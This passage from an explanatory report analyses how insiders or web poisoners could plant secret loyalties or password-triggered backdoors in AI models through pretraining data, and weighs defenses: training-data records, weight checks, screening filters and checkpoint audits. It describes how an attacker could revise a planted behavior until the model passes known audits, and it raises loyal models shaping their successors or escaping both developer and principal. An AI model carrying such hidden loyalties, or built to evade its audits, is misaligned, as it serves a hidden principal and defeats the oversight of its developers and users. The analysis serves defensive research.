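The formula doesn't apply to records of who changed a dataset, because one unauthorized change can expose an insider no matter how few documents it added.

### Records, screening and audits

To protect against insiders, Forethought recommends that AI companies prevent anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, audit each trained model for hidden behavior, and keep tamper-proof records of all training data. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that the leading companies did only the audits. If so, an insider's easiest attack would be to openly train a disloyal model and replace the audited one with it, which requires no poisoning. Pretraining poison becomes attractive to an insider mainly once a company has blocked simpler attacks like this.

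Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets January 1, 2027 as the target for having central records of all critical AI development. AI systems would search these records for suspicious behavior by people and by other AI systems. By October 2026, Anthropic had built a prototype that checks whether a model's output comes from a particular set of weights. This check protects against a swapped model, but it can't reveal poison that was already in the training data, because the approved weights would themselves be poisoned.

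According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company also used to review a representative sample of its post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the document that describes how its model Claude should behave. The review found nothing that existing checks had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely, and a later rerun also flagged nothing. This is weak evidence that the data contained no poison, because a sample can easily miss a few hundred documents. The review also didn't cover pretraining text.

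*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that screening is more promising if installing a loyalty takes much more poison than installing a simple backdoor. The poisoned documents might also be easier to recognize, since they have to convey who the principal is and what serving that principal involves. The paper cites *Phantom Transfer* as a counterexample, in which a language model failed to filter out the poison even though it had been told exactly how the attack worked. That attack planted only a favorable sentiment, and nobody has shown that text this innocuous can install a goal.

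Screening also flags clean documents. In a corpus of 10 billion documents, a filter that wrongly flags one clean document in 1,000 flags 10 million. Even if it catches all 250 poisoned documents, only one flagged document in 40,000 is poisoned. The developer can delete everything flagged and lose some good data, but can't examine each case by hand. Banerjee and Aarne suggest testing whether a filter still works by adding known malicious samples and seeing whether it catches them. This would also reveal an insider who had weakened the filter.

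Audits of the model don't depend on finding the documents, but an auditor who doesn't know the password may see only normal behavior. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the audits at every saved checkpoint, including right after pretraining. But early audits can miss a planted behavior that stays almost invisible until fine-tuning, as the agent command often did.

Unlike a chance error in training, a planted behavior can be designed around the audits if the insider knows them. *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations*, an April 2026 post, points out that such an insider can keep revising the attack until the model passes. Forethought therefore suggests restricting who knows the details of the audits and filters. Banerjee and Aarne note that this secrecy slows the work and gives more power to the few people who understand the whole system.

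An insider has few chances to revise a behavior planted in pretraining. A company rarely pretrains its largest model because doing so is expensive, so the attacker has to practice on smaller models and hope that the results carry over. Even among models of the same size, results varied widely between Hu and colleagues' runs, and an insider would get only one run. Testing the finished model for the behavior can also leave a record on the company's systems. In Banerjee's view, an attacker can confirm that a loyalty took hold only if it is at least somewhat detectable, and a defender might find the same signs.

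### Where the assessments differ

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that pretraining poison is precise enough to instill a sophisticated secret loyalty, but they leave the question open. Banerjee was more definite in an October 2025 post, *Secretly loyal AIs*, arguing that a pretraining attacker would see little of the process and could probably install only basic backdoors.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to an insider, who can see which documents reached the corpus and may be able to examine the model as it trains. But inside access doesn't make next-token prediction a more direct way to teach a goal. That part of the objection remains, since no pretraining study has installed a general loyalty.

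Forethought also doubts the near-term danger. It expects these attacks to become potentially catastrophic only when AI matches human experts at AI research, because only then could a loyal model shape its successors. It still wants the research done now so that defenses are ready and companies know which security measures to build. That threshold may be close, since Anthropic thinks AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, including in AI itself, as soon as early 2027. But a few hundred documents may not be enough to install a loyalty in a model capable of doing great harm with it.

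Banerjee agrees that secret loyalties will probably become a serious risk within a few years but argues that they are easier to defend against than goals that arise by accident in training. An accidental goal could be almost anything, but few people could both plausibly be the principal and arrange an attack. Banerjee counts roughly 25 high-priority candidates, plus another 500 to 2,000 if every insider with access to training is included, and auditors can test for loyalty to each one. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* makes the same point but warns that each test takes a lot of work, because the auditor has to separate real favoritism from noise across many situations. A model whose loyalty is triggered by a password would also pass these tests if they didn't include the password.

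An attacker can also be caught and punished, which may deter others. Once a company has traced a planted loyalty back to an employee, it can dismiss them and retrain the model with more confidence. Banerjee admits that this works less well against foreign intelligence services. The same is probably true of anonymous text on the web, which is hard to trace.

Banerjee also argues that a single attacker is unlikely to compromise every company, so models from different companies can check each other's work. This argument applies better to an insider than to an outsider who poisons the web. According to Graf and colleagues, the public web archive Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining collection and all of those in FineWeb, so the same poisoned page could reach several developers. The developers' filters and post-training differ, which might still keep the behavior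 from appearing in all their models. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will get far ahead of the rest, which would leave no equal to check its work.

Banerjee expects attackers to rely on automated AI researchers, because planting a loyalty will probably be too hard for one person. A company could then look for the attack by checking what its employees ask those systems to do. This would miss an insider who prepared the poison elsewhere, which attackers can do with outside computing power, according to the April 2026 post.

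The same post adds that the attacker has to solve a version of the alignment problem, since the model must acquire one particular goal and no other. An attacker who gets this wrong might hand power to a model that serves neither its developer nor its supposed principal. That risk should deter a cautious person, but the post predicts that many attackers would accept even a 90% risk of losing control to AI for a 10% chance at a loyal superintelligence.
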